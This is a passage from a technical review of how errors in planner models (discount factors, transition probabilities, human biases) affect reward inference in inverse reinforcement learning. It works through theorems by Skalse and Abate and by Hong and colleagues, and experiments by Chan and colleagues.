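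The agent can also go wrong if the person's impatience is a preference, so that 0.98 is the right factor. Suppose this time that the detour gives no reward, as in the first row. The person takes the direct route 73% of the time. An agent that assumes 0.99 can't tell the first row from the last, since both make the direct route better by 1 at that factor. If it settles on the last row and keeps planning with 0.99, it correctly takes the direct route. If someone then corrects its discount factor to 0.98 without repeating the inference, it switches to the detour.

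The general proof covers both cases. It involves three discount factors: the one the agent assumes, the one the person has, and the one used to compare the rewards. Since the first two differ, the third must differ from at least one of them.

Suppose the third discount factor differs from the agent's. Then some reward function, such as 0.99 for entering the middle state and −1 for leaving it, makes all policies equally good at the agent's discount factor but not at the third. The agent's model predicts the same behaviour for this reward and its negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders at the third discount factor. The model therefore fails Condition 2 of the robustness definition, which requires the agent to succeed when its model is correct.

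If the third factor differs from the person's, two people with opposite rewards of this kind behave identically, so the agent infers the same reward for both. Their true rewards are a STARC distance of 1 apart, so by the triangle inequality the inferred reward is at least 0.5 from one of them.

The limit of 0.5 comes from this, and it is a very weak standard. A reward function that is zero everywhere is also at a distance of 0.5 from every reward that distinguishes between policies, so an agent that learnt nothing and inferred zero would meet a tolerance of 0.5 whichever of those rewards was the true one.

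Smaller rewards can have the same effect if repayment comes later, because errors in the discount factor matter more over long delays, as in the delayed-reward example. With repayment after a hundred steps, an x of 4.3 is enough to overturn an advantage of 1.

The error is also hard to avoid. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of human discounting vary fairly widely, citing a 2009 meta-analysis by Percoco and Nijkamp. In reinforcement learning, researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and Skalse and Abate point out that it can be hard to tell from a policy which discount factor produced it.

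### A floor that may be slippery

The theorem on transition probabilities has the same form. If a planner model's predictions don't change under S'-redistribution with the transition probabilities it uses, the model isn't robust to any error in those probabilities, even an arbitrarily small one that affects a single action in a single state. The tolerance can again be anything below 0.5.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid whose edges wrap around, so that someone who walks off the top reappears at the bottom. The person can try to move up, down, left or right. The move always succeeds on an ordinary floor, but on a slippery floor the person goes straight ahead, diagonally left or diagonally right, each with probability 1/3.

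The following two reward functions depend only on the direction in which the person actually moves.

| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right, up or down | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left, up or down | −1 | −2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right gives an average reward of 1 under both rewards (for reward B, (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1). Trying to go left gives −1 under both, and trying to go up or down gives 0. The two rewards therefore produce identical behaviour. The ordinary floor has no diagonal moves, so reward A favours going right and reward B favours going left. The STARC distance between them rises from 0 to 1.

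Suppose two people believe that the floor is slippery when it isn't, and the agent assumes that they know the truth. Both mostly try to go right, so the agent infers that going right is good. That is true for the person with reward A, but the person with reward B was hoping for the diagonal moves, and the agent sends them in the worst direction available.

A floor on which two thirds of moves go astray is very different from an ordinary one, but the example also works with much less slipping. If the person expects to drift to each side with a probability of only 1%, a reward of 99 for each diagonal move to the right again balances the −1 for going straight:

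0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 99 = 1

Suppose an action leads to one state with probability p and otherwise to another. Raising the reward for the first state by (1 − p)k and lowering the reward for the second by pk leaves the average reward unchanged. If the probability of the first state is q instead, the average reward changes by (q − p)k. Any error in the probability, however small, can therefore change the average reward by any amount if k can be large enough, and a smaller error requires a larger k.

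At the fork, an error of one percentage point can change which route is best, even when the rewards aren't extreme. With a 0.2 chance of slipping, the bridge is worth 8 under the original rewards, and it would also be worth 8 if a dry crossing gave 30 and the marsh gave −80. If the chance of slipping falls to 0.19, the bridge is worth 8.1 under the original rewards, so the road, at 9, is still better. Under the other rewards, the bridge is worth 9.1, which makes it better than the road.

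When the model is wrong about only one action in one state, the same method can make that action dominate the comparison. Almost all the value comes from taking the action as often as possible under one reward, and from avoiding it under the other. Both rewards predict the same behaviour with one set of probabilities, but with the other set they disagree almost completely.

### How many rewards have a bad partner?

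In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate found that every reward belongs to a bad pair when the error is in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. If either of these changes between inference and use, then for every true reward there is another reward that explains the behaviour equally well but ranks policies very differently after the change.

The reason is that the invisible part of the reward can be arbitrarily large. Adding a huge loan of the kind in the three-state example to any reward changes nothing at a discount factor of 0.99, but at 0.98 the loan determines which route is best. Adding the opposite loan instead nearly reverses the order of policies. The two resulting rewards are at a STARC distance of nearly 1 from each other, so at least one of them is nearly 0.5 or more from the original.

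An algorithm that prefers small rewards would choose the plain reward over one with a loan of 200. But Skalse and Abate argue that this preference can't restore the general guarantee by itself. Even if the agent never infers a reward with a huge loan, a person's actual reward may include one. And even if nobody has such a reward, an agent without the preference may still infer it. A guarantee would have to restrict both the rewards people can have and the rewards the agent can infer.

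The theorem on small changes in the policy is an exception. Its bad pairs consist of rewards under which the person is almost indifferent between all policies. If the agent has good reason to think the person cares more than some minimum amount about the outcome, it can exclude the pairs used in the proof.

### Do more realistic planner models avoid the problem?

The results apply beyond the three standard models because the proofs rely on only a few general properties. The perturbation theorem covers every continuous planner model, and the theorem on transition probabilities covers every model that is unaffected by S'-redistribution. The longer paper adds that a model fails in the same way if it computes behaviour from Q⋆ (the values a perfect planner would calculate) alone, whatever rule it uses to turn those values into choices.

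Skalse and Abate left open whether a small error in a hyperbolic discount rate has the same effect as an error in γ. Later that year, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examined how much an agent can learn about a hyperbolic discounter when its planner model is correct. They conclude that behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough to identify the right optimal policy. Most of their results assume that every episode ends after a limited number of steps, because the total value of a hyperbolic discounter's future rewards could otherwise be infinite.

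The difficulty arises because hyperbolic discounting causes preference reversals. For example, suppose a person can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy the benefits for 30. At either of the first two steps, the person can go home for 0 instead. As before, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its size. At the start, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person prefers it to going home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person prefers to go home. Only exponential discounting never produces such reversals, and under any other kind there is no single answer to which policy is best.

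A second person can behave exactly the same way for different reasons. Suppose both people are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and, at each step, value an action as if they will follow the best plan afterward.

| | Wants to exercise | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −3 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 4 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

For the second person, exercising at the gym is worth −3 + 4/2 = −1, the same as for the first. Seen from the start, the second person's best plan is to buy the membership and go home, which is worth 1. Both people therefore buy the membership 73% of the time and, once at the gym, exercise 27% of the time. But only the first person's best plan, as seen from the start, includes exercise. An agent meant to help them carry out the plans they made at the start can't tell from this behaviour whether to encourage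 them to exercise.

This failure occurs even when the planner model is correct, so it isn't a result about misspecification. It still matters for robustness, because if the agent's task is to find the best plan as seen from the start, the hyperbolic model in this example fails Condition 2 and isn't robust to any error. The theorem on transition probabilities also applies to a hyperbolic discounter who cares only about average outcomes, since redistribution leaves those averages unchanged.

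People who respond to risk care about more than the average reward. Someone who gives losses more weight than gains would not treat a dry crossing worth 10 and a marsh worth −9 as equivalent to rewards of 30 and −89, even though the averages are the same. That person's behaviour can reveal differences that the standard models miss, so the theorem on transition probabilities doesn't directly apply. Skalse and Abate left models of this kind, including prospect theory, to future work. The perturbation theorem still applies to any such model that is continuous.

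## When does a better planner model guarantee a better reward?

Hong and colleagues also proved that, under one main condition, a small model error guarantees a small reward error. Their agent already knows the form of the reward function and only has to infer a parameter θ, which may be a single number or a list of numbers.

Write θ* for the true parameter and θ̂ for the one the agent infers. Let D(θ) be the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the planner model's prediction for θ, averaged over the states the person visits. The theorem by Hong and colleagues states that

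E[ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × D(θ*)

The left side is the expected squared error in the parameter. On the right, D(θ*) is the weighted model error defined earlier, and c is a positive constant from a condition called strong log-concavity. The bound is linear in the KL divergence but limits the square of the error, so a designer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the bound on the error itself.

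### Strong log-concavity

Suppose we plot the log-probability of an action against θ. Strong log-concavity requires this curve to bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is −c. Written out for a planner model f, with ∇ for the gradient in θ, the condition is

log f(a | s; θ') ≤ log f(a | s; θ) + ∇ log f(a | s; θ) · (θ' − θ) − (c/2) ‖θ' − θ‖²

(The published version reverses the sign of the gradient term.) A curve of this shape has at most one peak, so once raising θ starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues find this natural. In their example, making chocolate more rewarding will never make someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla switch to vanilla.

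The size of c depends on how random the choices are. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who chooses between two options whose rewards differ by θ, the second derivative of either log-probability with respect to θ is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. If the agent can rule out differences larger than 1 in either direction, c is 0.197 and the factor 2/c is about 10. If it can only rule out differences larger than 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the factor rises to about 300. The guarantee is weak for someone who may have strong preferences, because strong preferences make choices so consistent that they barely change with θ.

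Having one peak is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a person choosing between two options picks at random 5% of the time and is otherwise Boltzmann-rational. They will pick each option at least 2.5% of the time, however bad it is, so an option's log-probability levels off as its reward falls. The curve therefore bends upwards, which breaks the condition. Adding occasional lapses to the Boltzmann model thus removes the guarantee, even though it makes the model more realistic.

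The condition can also fail when a person plans several steps ahead. In a counterexample by Hong and colleagues, a person stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and the value of moving up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best choice exactly when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, so the best alternative must be worth 6. With one such alternative and β = 1, the person moves up 88% of the time when θ is 2 or 8, but only 27% of the time when θ is 5.

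The agent can't tell from behaviour in the middle cell alone whether θ is 2 or 8. Behaviour in other cells could show which value is right, but if the person rarely visits those cells, both values will fit the data almost equally well. A slight error in the planner model may then make the agent choose the wrong value, and the error in θ would jump to 6.

### Why the bound holds

With unlimited data, the proof takes only a few lines. Let L(θ) be the average log-likelihood of the person's real choices under the planner model. The agent picks the θ̂ at which L is highest. If L is strongly concave with constant c, it must fall by at least (c/2) times the squared distance as we move away from its peak:

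(c/2) ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ̂) − L(θ*)

As explained earlier, the average log-likelihood equals a term that does not depend on the reward, minus the KL divergence. The right side is therefore D(θ*) − D(θ̂). Since D(θ̂) can't be negative, this difference is at most D(θ*). Multiplying by 2/c gives the bound.

This argument requires weaker assumptions than the published theorem. Hong and colleagues require the condition to hold for both the planner model and the person's real policy, and for every action in every state. A single state in which the choice doesn't depend on θ violates it, because the log-likelihood there is constant in θ and has no curvature. The short proof requires only that the planner model's log-likelihood is strongly concave on average over the person's choices. It assumes nothing about how the person would behave under other rewards, which nobody could observe. Hong and colleagues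 expected that weaker assumptions would be enough.

No general bound of this form can have a smaller constant, as a thermostat example shows. Suppose a person wants a room at 20 degrees but habitually sets the thermostat one degree too high on average, with settings that vary around 21 with a standard deviation of 2. The agent's model has the right standard deviation but omits the habit, so the agent infers that the person wants 21 degrees. Then c is 1/2² = 0.25 and D(θ*) is 1²/(2 × 2²) = 0.125, so the bound is (2/c)D(θ*) = 8 × 0.125 = 1, which equals the squared error. For any habit of size b and any standard deviation σ, c is 1/σ² and the divergence is b²/(2σ²), so the bound is b², again equal to the squared error.

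The bound is also fairly tight in the delayed-reward example, where c is at least 0.174 between the inferred and the true later reward. For the person with a discount factor of 0.90, the squared error is 1.51 and the bound is 1.74. For the person at 0.94, the bound guarantees an inferred later reward of at least 1.14. The agent waits for anything above 1.11, so its regret must be zero. At 0.93, the bound guarantees only 1.01, and the agent makes the wrong choice.

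### A better fit can give a worse reward

Hong and colleagues' theorem only puts an upper bound on the error in the inferred reward. This bound can fall while the error rises, so the theorem doesn't support their conclusion that, under their assumptions, refining the planner model will steadily improve the inferred reward.

A planner model that predicts a person's behaviour better can still lead to a worse inferred reward. Suppose another person also wants 20 degrees but has no habit of aiming high, and their settings again have a standard deviation of 2. One planner model has a standard deviation of 4. Its KL divergence from the person's behaviour is 0.32, but using it still gives the right temperature, because the average setting is 20. A second model has the right standard deviation but treats people as aiming one degree too low. Its KL divergence is only 0.125, but using it gives an inferred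 temperature of 21 degrees.

The step of the proof that drops D(θ̂) explains this. Before that step, the bound depends on D(θ*) − D(θ̂), which is how much the agent can improve its fit by choosing the wrong reward. In the first model, no change of temperature makes up for the wrong standard deviation, so the difference is zero and the reward is right. In the second, moving the temperature to 21 removes the whole divergence. A model error distorts the reward only to the extent that a change in the reward can compensate for it. A designer who wants better rewards should therefore look first for errors that the reward can compensate for, such as a wrong discount factor, even if other errors make the predictions worse.

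The published proof has a mistake at a related point. It adds up two inequalities, one for the person's policy and one for the planner model, and arrives at a difference between two averages:

average of log[ g(a; θ*) / f(a; θ*) ] − average of log[ g(a; θ̂) / f(a; θ̂) ]

Here g is the person's real policy and f is the planner model. Both averages are taken over choices made by a person whose parameter is θ*. The proof treats the second average as a KL divergence, which can't be negative, and drops it. But it would be a KL divergence only if the choices came from a person whose parameter was θ̂.

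For the person who aims one degree too high, the second average is −0.125, while the KL divergence at 21 degrees is +0.125. Replacing the average with the KL divergence would give a bound of 8 × (0.125 − 0.125) = 0, which is too low because the squared error is 1. The short proof does not use this average, so the theorem still holds for unlimited data.

The bound leaves out the sampling error that comes with a finite dataset. Hong and colleagues avoid this error by assuming that the true parameter is the one that fits the dataset best under the correct model. But a hundred settings by an unbiased person would still leave an expected squared error of 0.04, even if the planner model were perfect and D(θ*) were zero.

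### Wrong beliefs and wrong discount factors

A designer needs an estimate of D(θ*) to use the bound. Hong and colleagues derive limits on D(θ*) for two kinds of error, when both the person and the planner model follow the causal-entropy formula with α = 1.

The first kind is a false belief about how the world works. Some people overestimate their control over chance events, for instance. Hong and colleagues represent this by raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At the fork, with n = 2, a walker with this bias would put the chance of slipping at 6% instead of 20%. Let Δ be the largest gap between the person's transition probabilities and the model's, adding up the differences over all next states. At the fork, it is 0.28. Then

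D(θ*) ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, that any step can give. For a person with discount factor γ₁ and a model that assumes γ₂, the corresponding limit is

D(θ*) ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × R_max × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

Both limits shrink to zero as the error does, but they can be very loose. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the second limit is about 7.3. By comparison, a planner model that ignored the reward and gave all four actions the same probability would have a divergence of at most log 4, or 1.39. With one discount factor at 0.90, the second limit is below 1.39 only if the other is within about 0.002 of it. For discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the second limit is 400.

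Hoeffding's lemma gives a tighter bound. When two policies both have the exponential form, their KL divergence is at most half the square of the largest difference between their action values. Changing the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.89 changes these values by at most 0.91, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices, so the divergence is at most 0.41. For discount factors of 0.90 and 0.899, the divergence is at most 0.005, compared with 0.79 from the published formula. Because this bound falls with the square of the discount error, the bound on the reward error falls in proportion to the discount error.

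This is consistent with the theorem that no discount error is small enough to be safe, because that theorem allows rewards of any size, while both formulas here include R_max.

### The objections

Skalse and Abate dispute the assumptions behind the bound. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, and Skalse and Abate argue that this is false in most real cases. They also reject the distance between parameters as a measure of reward error, for the reasons given earlier. They call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

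Hong and colleagues anticipated much of this. They set aside the problem of several rewards fitting equally well because they see it as separate from misspecification, but they suggest that later work should treat the two together. They regard squared distance as a natural and general measure, but admit that rewards may not vary smoothly with their parameters. They give the grid counterexample to log-concavity themselves, and warn that someone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could get "catastrophically bad inference" without knowing it.

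The objections about uniqueness and log-concavity are closely connected. If the average log-likelihood is strongly concave, it has only one peak, so a single parameter fits best. Conversely, if the agent allows any reward function, potential shaping and S'-redistribution change the reward without changing what the standard planner models predict. The log-likelihood is flat in those directions, so c is zero and there is no bound.

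The positive theorem can therefore apply only if the designer has chosen a family of rewards in which every change to the parameter changes behaviour. Hong and colleagues use such families in their experiments, where the only unknown is one number, such as the reward for reaching a goal. The theorem also assumes that the family contains the true reward. This is a strong assumption about what a person wants, and a better planner model does not make it true.

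Skalse and Abate concede that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but add that this is hard to do safely because the restricted set must still contain the true reward. They also concede that the STARC distance is demanding, and that weaker guarantees may be possible with other measures.

### What changes when rewards have a limit

The three-state example shows how much a limit on rewards helps. A person can go straight to the end for a reward of d, or enter a middle state for a reward of u and then leave it for a reward of v. The person's discount factor is 0.98, but the agent assumes it is 0.99, which is the right factor for judging the outcome. Suppose now that every reward must lie between −10 and 10.

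To the person, the detour is better than the direct route by u + 0.98v − d. With unlimited data, the agent recovers this number but treats it as the advantage at a discount factor of 0.99. The real advantage at 0.99 is u + 0.99v − d, so the agent is off by 0.01v, which is at most 0.1. It takes the wrong route only if the routes differ by less than that, so it never loses more than 0.1. If the discount error shrinks to 0.001, the maximum loss shrinks to 0.01.

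Normalised regret does not shrink as the discount error shrinks. Take u = 9.85, v = −10 and d = 0. The detour is worth 0.05 to the person and −0.05 at a discount factor of 0.99. The agent takes the detour and loses only 0.05, but its normalised regret is 1 because the detour is the worse of the two options. If the person's discount factor is 0.989 and u is 9.895, the loss falls to 0.005, but normalised regret is still 1. However small the discount error is, it can reverse the apparent preference of a person who is close enough to indifferent.

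To rule this out, the agent must also know that the stakes are not too low. If one route is always better than the other by at least 0.1, a discount error of 0.01 can't mislead the agent. In general, the discount error times the largest possible reward must be smaller than the smallest difference the person might care about. A limit on rewards protects against large absolute losses, but protecting against large normalised losses also requires a minimum stake.

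The bound by Hong and colleagues concerns one true reward at a time, while Skalse and Abate want to cover every reward a person might have. They also describe a less strict version of their approach, in which a designer picks a set of likely rewards that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability, and makes sure that the agent also chooses from this set when it can. If the planner model is robust within the set, the inferred reward will be close to the true one with at least 95% probability.

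Suppose v is −10 for everyone, and the true advantage of the detour is equally likely to be any number between −1 and 1. An agent that is wrong about the discount factor by 0.01 will choose the wrong route for 5% of people and lose 0.05 on average in those cases, so the average loss over everyone is 0.0025. If the discount error is ten times smaller, the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes and loses a tenth as much per mistake, so the average loss is a hundred times smaller. The worst-case normalised regret is the same for both errors.

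So within a family of limited rewards, better planner models reduce expected losses. But a better model alone does not guarantee smaller losses for every person when losses are measured relative to what that person has at stake.

### When low stakes become high stakes

Small absolute losses are only reassuring if the stakes stay low when someone uses the reward elsewhere. Hong and colleagues give no bound on regret in that case. But if the reward is a weighted sum of features and θ contains the weights, we need to know only one thing about the new environment. For each policy, let μ be the expected discounted total of each feature. Write μ_best for the policy that is really best and μ_agent for the one the agent chooses. Then

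regret ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ × ‖μ_best − μ_agent‖

The regret is θ* · (μ_best − μ_agent). Under θ̂, the agent's chosen policy scores at least as well as the truly best policy, so θ̂ · (μ_best − μ_agent) is zero or negative. Subtracting this term from the regret gives (θ* − θ̂) · (μ_best − μ_agent), which is at least as large as the regret and at most the product above, so the regret is also at most that product.

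In the delayed-reward example, the bound for the person with a discount factor of 0.98 guarantees that the inferred later reward is within 0.20 of the true one. In the original ten-step choice, this limits regret to 0.18. If the choice is between 19 early rewards and 10 later ones, all available at once, it limits regret to 2, and the actual regret is 1. If both offers contain a hundred times as many rewards, the limit is 200 and the actual regret is 100. The error in the reward is the same in all three cases, but the limit on regret grows in proportion to how often the misjudged reward occurs.

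A second danger is that a person can be nearly indifferent for two reasons. They may care little about either option, or they may care a great deal about several things that cancel out, as the person with u = 9.85 and v = −10 does.

Two agents, both with a discount factor of 0.99, watch this person. One knows that leaving the middle state carries a penalty of 10, so it infers only u, which it estimates at 9.95. The other wrongly assumes that leaving carries no penalty and estimates u at 0.05. Both predict the person's behaviour equally well.

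Suppose the environment changes so that people can leave the middle state without penalty, while the direct route gives a reward of 1. The first agent still goes to the middle state, which is right, so its error of 0.1 from the wrong discount factor does no harm. The second agent takes the direct route and loses 8.85. It would have made the same mistake with a perfect planner model, because its family of rewards did not contain the true reward.

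In this case the assumption about the reward matters far more than the discount factor, because it determines whether a small error stays small in a new environment. We can't tell from behaviour in the old environment which assumption is right.

### The same dispute in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians have had a similar argument about errors in the likelihood model, the Bayesian counterpart of the planner model. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan found that models arbitrarily close to the original can lead to almost any conclusion that the prior allowed, however much data there is. They called this Bayesian brittleness. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, showed that inference is stable if one measures the change to the model differently.

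Sprungk compares log-likelihoods at the data that the agent has actually observed. Suppose we scale both likelihoods so that the best-fitting hypothesis has a likelihood of 1. Then

change in posterior ≤ (average change in log-likelihood) / Z

The averages are over the prior, and Z is the average likelihood under the original model. The change in the posterior is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two posteriors assign to the same event.

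Whether a planner model counts as close to the person depends on the measure, as the example of the bias hidden around the observed actions shows. The KL divergence between the person and the planner model was only 0.012 there, because the person rarely chose from the critical interval. But the agent had observed a choice from that interval, and at that choice, after scaling, the hidden bias changes the log-likelihood of almost every θ by about 20. We should expect a large change in the conclusion when the two models differ this much on the observed choice, even though they are close on average over everything the person might do.

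Sprungk also finds that inference becomes more sensitive to errors in the model as data accumulate. Z gets smaller as the posterior concentrates on fewer hypotheses, so the bound gets weaker. In IRL, a fixed error in each predicted choice also adds up over many choices. (*A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) proves a stronger form of stability, but for errors in the prior, so it doesn't cover errors in the planner model.)

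This growing sensitivity is compatible with the bound by Hong and colleagues, as the example of the first thermostat user shows. Suppose the agent starts with almost no idea of the temperature the person wants. After one setting, its posterior has a standard deviation of 2 degrees and is centred one degree higher than it would be under the correct model. The total variation distance between the two posteriors is 0.20. After a hundred settings, the centres are still one degree apart, but the standard deviation is 0.2 degrees and the distance is 0.99.

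The agent's best estimate is no worse than before, but the agent has become far too sure of it. If its posterior is centred on 21 degrees, the agent puts the chance that the person wants 20 degrees or less at 31% after one setting and at about 3 in 10 million after a hundred.

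## What happened in experiments with biased demonstrators?

The theorems describe worst cases and well-behaved families of rewards. To find out how much damage an ordinary bias does, researchers have had agents learn by observing biased demonstrators, who are sometimes real people but usually simulated. As Chan and colleagues explain, experimenters who infer real people's rewards from what they do or report must first assume something about those people's biases, and might never notice if the assumption was wrong.

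### Better models and smaller reward errors

In 2022, Hong and colleagues tested their bound on the reward error, starting with three gridworlds of eight squares by four. A simulated person tries to reach a goal worth θ without getting stuck in lava, and can stop early at a waypoint worth 1. Each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The true θ is 3, and the agent picks a value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues computed the person's choice probabilities exactly instead of sampling them, so none of the error comes from limited data.

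The agent always assumed that the person was unbiased but made random errors. In one set of tests, the person had an illusion of control. They underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal past lava that a well-informed person would avoid. Because the agent assumed the person knew the risk, it could explain this only with a higher θ. In another set, the person was short-sighted and preferred the nearby waypoint, which suggests a lower θ.

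In all three gridworlds, small model errors led to small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence. The divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. In one gridworld, both the reward error and the divergence rose fastest as the person's belief about slipping got worse.

Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land on a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, with 32 candidate values, and each dataset contained 10,000 observations. The planner model was a near-optimal pilot trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the biased pilots misjudged how strongly the thrusters accelerate the lander, so they used too little power and landed short of the pad. The experimenters had stopped training others before they finished learning. The reward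 error was again larger when the divergence was larger.

Finally, ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate their pooled play and treated it as the true human policy. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. This time the researchers kept the demonstrator fixed and varied the planner model, which acted like the imitated players with probability α and like the near-optimal pilot otherwise. As α rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell.

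Part of this result follows from the way the model improved. At α = 0.5, half of the model is a perfect copy of the human policy, so its KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, whatever the human policy is. The divergence can only fall as α rises, and at α = 1 the model is exactly right. In practice, researchers who improve a planner model have no perfect copy to mix in, so they correct one bias and leave others. The thermostat example showed that a model can then predict better and still lead to a worse inferred reward.

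Having only one unknown number, θ, also limits the possible errors in the inferred reward. In the gridworlds, the agent's estimate of θ could be at most 2 too low or 1 too high. None of the candidate reward functions contained the huge offsetting rewards used in the theorems on discount factors and transition probabilities. The experiments therefore support the positive theorem in the setting it describes but don't test the negative ones.

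Hong and colleagues didn't measure regret either. In Lunar Lander, an agent that is wrong about the pad's position will still land on it unless the error exceeds half the pad's width. Reward error could therefore fall smoothly while regret changes suddenly, as in the delayed-reward example.

### Biases that reveal more than rational behaviour

Chan and colleagues (2021) first gave the agent exactly the right planner model, to find out the most that a biased person's behaviour can reveal about their rewards.

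They described each bias as a change to the equation for Q⋆. Their simulated people could choose noisily, overestimate or underestimate their control over chance, weigh losses differently from gains, or care about the best moment of an experience instead of the sum. There were three kinds of short-sightedness: a low discount factor, a planning horizon of a few steps, and hyperbolic discounting. Optimists misjudged probabilities in favour of good outcomes:

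believed probability of s' ∝ true probability of s' × exp(ω × value of reaching s')

At the fork, a dry crossing is worth 10 and a slip is worth 0. An optimist with ω = 0.1 would put the chance of slipping at about 8% instead of 20%. The bridge would then seem worth about 9.2, so the optimist would prefer it to the road.

Chan and colleagues tested these biases in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each. Three states each had an unknown reward with four possible values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The agent watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact Bayesian probability of each candidate. The measure was log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the true reward. It is zero for an agent that is certain of the true reward and log 64, or 4.16, for one that has learnt nothing.

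Many bias settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. But with enough data, every bias except the one about gains and losses had at least one setting at which the agent learnt more than from a perfectly rational person. Optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the best results, followed by the bias about control, at a setting where people underestimated their control, and then Boltzmann noise with β = 10.

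These comparisons used the best setting for each bias, which favours the biased demonstrators. The results were statistically significant, but with more than 800,000 simulated observations, even a tiny difference would have been.

In a five-by-five gridworld, a person's bias can help an agent infer rewards. The grid contains holes with a penalty of 10 and two reward cells worth between 0 and 4 each. Suppose the agent knows that the farther cell is worth 4 but not whether the closer one is worth 1 or 0. A rational person walks around the hole to the larger reward in both cases, so the agent learns nothing about the closer cell. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the closer cell only if it is worth 1, so an agent that knows about this short horizon can tell which value is correct.

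Optimism helps in a similar way. At certain squares beside a hole, a rational person moves away from the hole regardless of which of the two cells is worth more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the better cell, so the move reveals which one it is.

A bias can help an observer infer only those rewards that change the biased person's behaviour. Someone who sees no further than the nearer cell acts the same whether the farther cell is worth 2 or 4, so an observer can't tell which it is from their behaviour.

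Chan and colleagues measure how informative behaviour is by the mutual information between policy and reward, which is how much knowing the policy reduces the agent's uncertainty about the reward on average. They prove that for some sets of candidate rewards, the agent learns nothing about the reward from a rational person's policy but can identify it exactly from a Boltzmann-rational person's policy. The walker at the fork was an example, because only the occasional bridge crossings showed how bad the marsh was.

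They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the agent knew how many. The table adds results from a second inference method that estimates the reward weights directly. Cosine similarity is 1 if the estimated weights are in the right proportions.

| Driver's horizon | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Normalised return |
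|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four candidate rewards, an agent that has learnt nothing has a log loss of 1.386, so the driver with the longest horizon revealed almost nothing about its reward. It merged between the same two cars under all four rewards. Drivers with shorter horizons did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they went off the road to overtake.

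The last column gives the true return an agent gets by acting on the estimated reward. This return doesn't closely follow the estimate's accuracy. The nearly perfect estimate gave a lower return than the slightly worse one, and an estimate with a similarity of only 0.350 still gave a return of 0.856. The agent's ability to optimise the reward and the demands of the task also affect the return.

### The cost of assuming Boltzmann rationality

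Next, Chan and colleagues made the agent assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, regardless of the person's real bias. This wrong model increased log loss far more than the biases themselves had, both in the random environments and in the driving task. In some cases the agent would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

Their example is the short-sighted person described earlier, who plans no more than four steps ahead and misleads the agent by walking to the nearer reward. A simplified version shows how watching a single walk can leave the agent worse off than relying on its prior. Suppose the person chooses once between a reward three steps away and another seven steps away. Each is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, all 25 combinations are equally likely, and the discount factor is 0.99. The near reward is actually worth 1 and the far one 4, but the person can't plan seven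 steps ahead and takes the near one.

A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 would make this choice with a probability of about one in a trillion. The agent therefore almost rules out the truth, and its log loss rises from log 25, or 3.2, to about 30. If it assumed β = 1, it would expect more mistakes, and its log loss would be only 5.4. Much of the increase in log loss comes from assuming that people rarely make large mistakes.

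The higher log loss doesn't increase regret in this case. After watching the person, the agent takes the near reward and loses 2.76 compared with taking the far one. If it had kept its prior, it would have expected both rewards to be worth 2 and would still have taken the near one. Log loss measures how little probability the agent assigns to the true reward, so it can rise a lot without changing what the agent does.

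Chan and colleagues also tested models that were only partly wrong. An agent that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness could help. An agent that assumed a low discount factor learnt more from a person with a short horizon than a Boltzmann agent did, and so did an agent that assumed a short horizon when the person had a low discount factor. So the agent benefited from a model that was wrong in detail but included the main reason for the person's behaviour. Whether an agent could discover that reason by itself is a separate problem.

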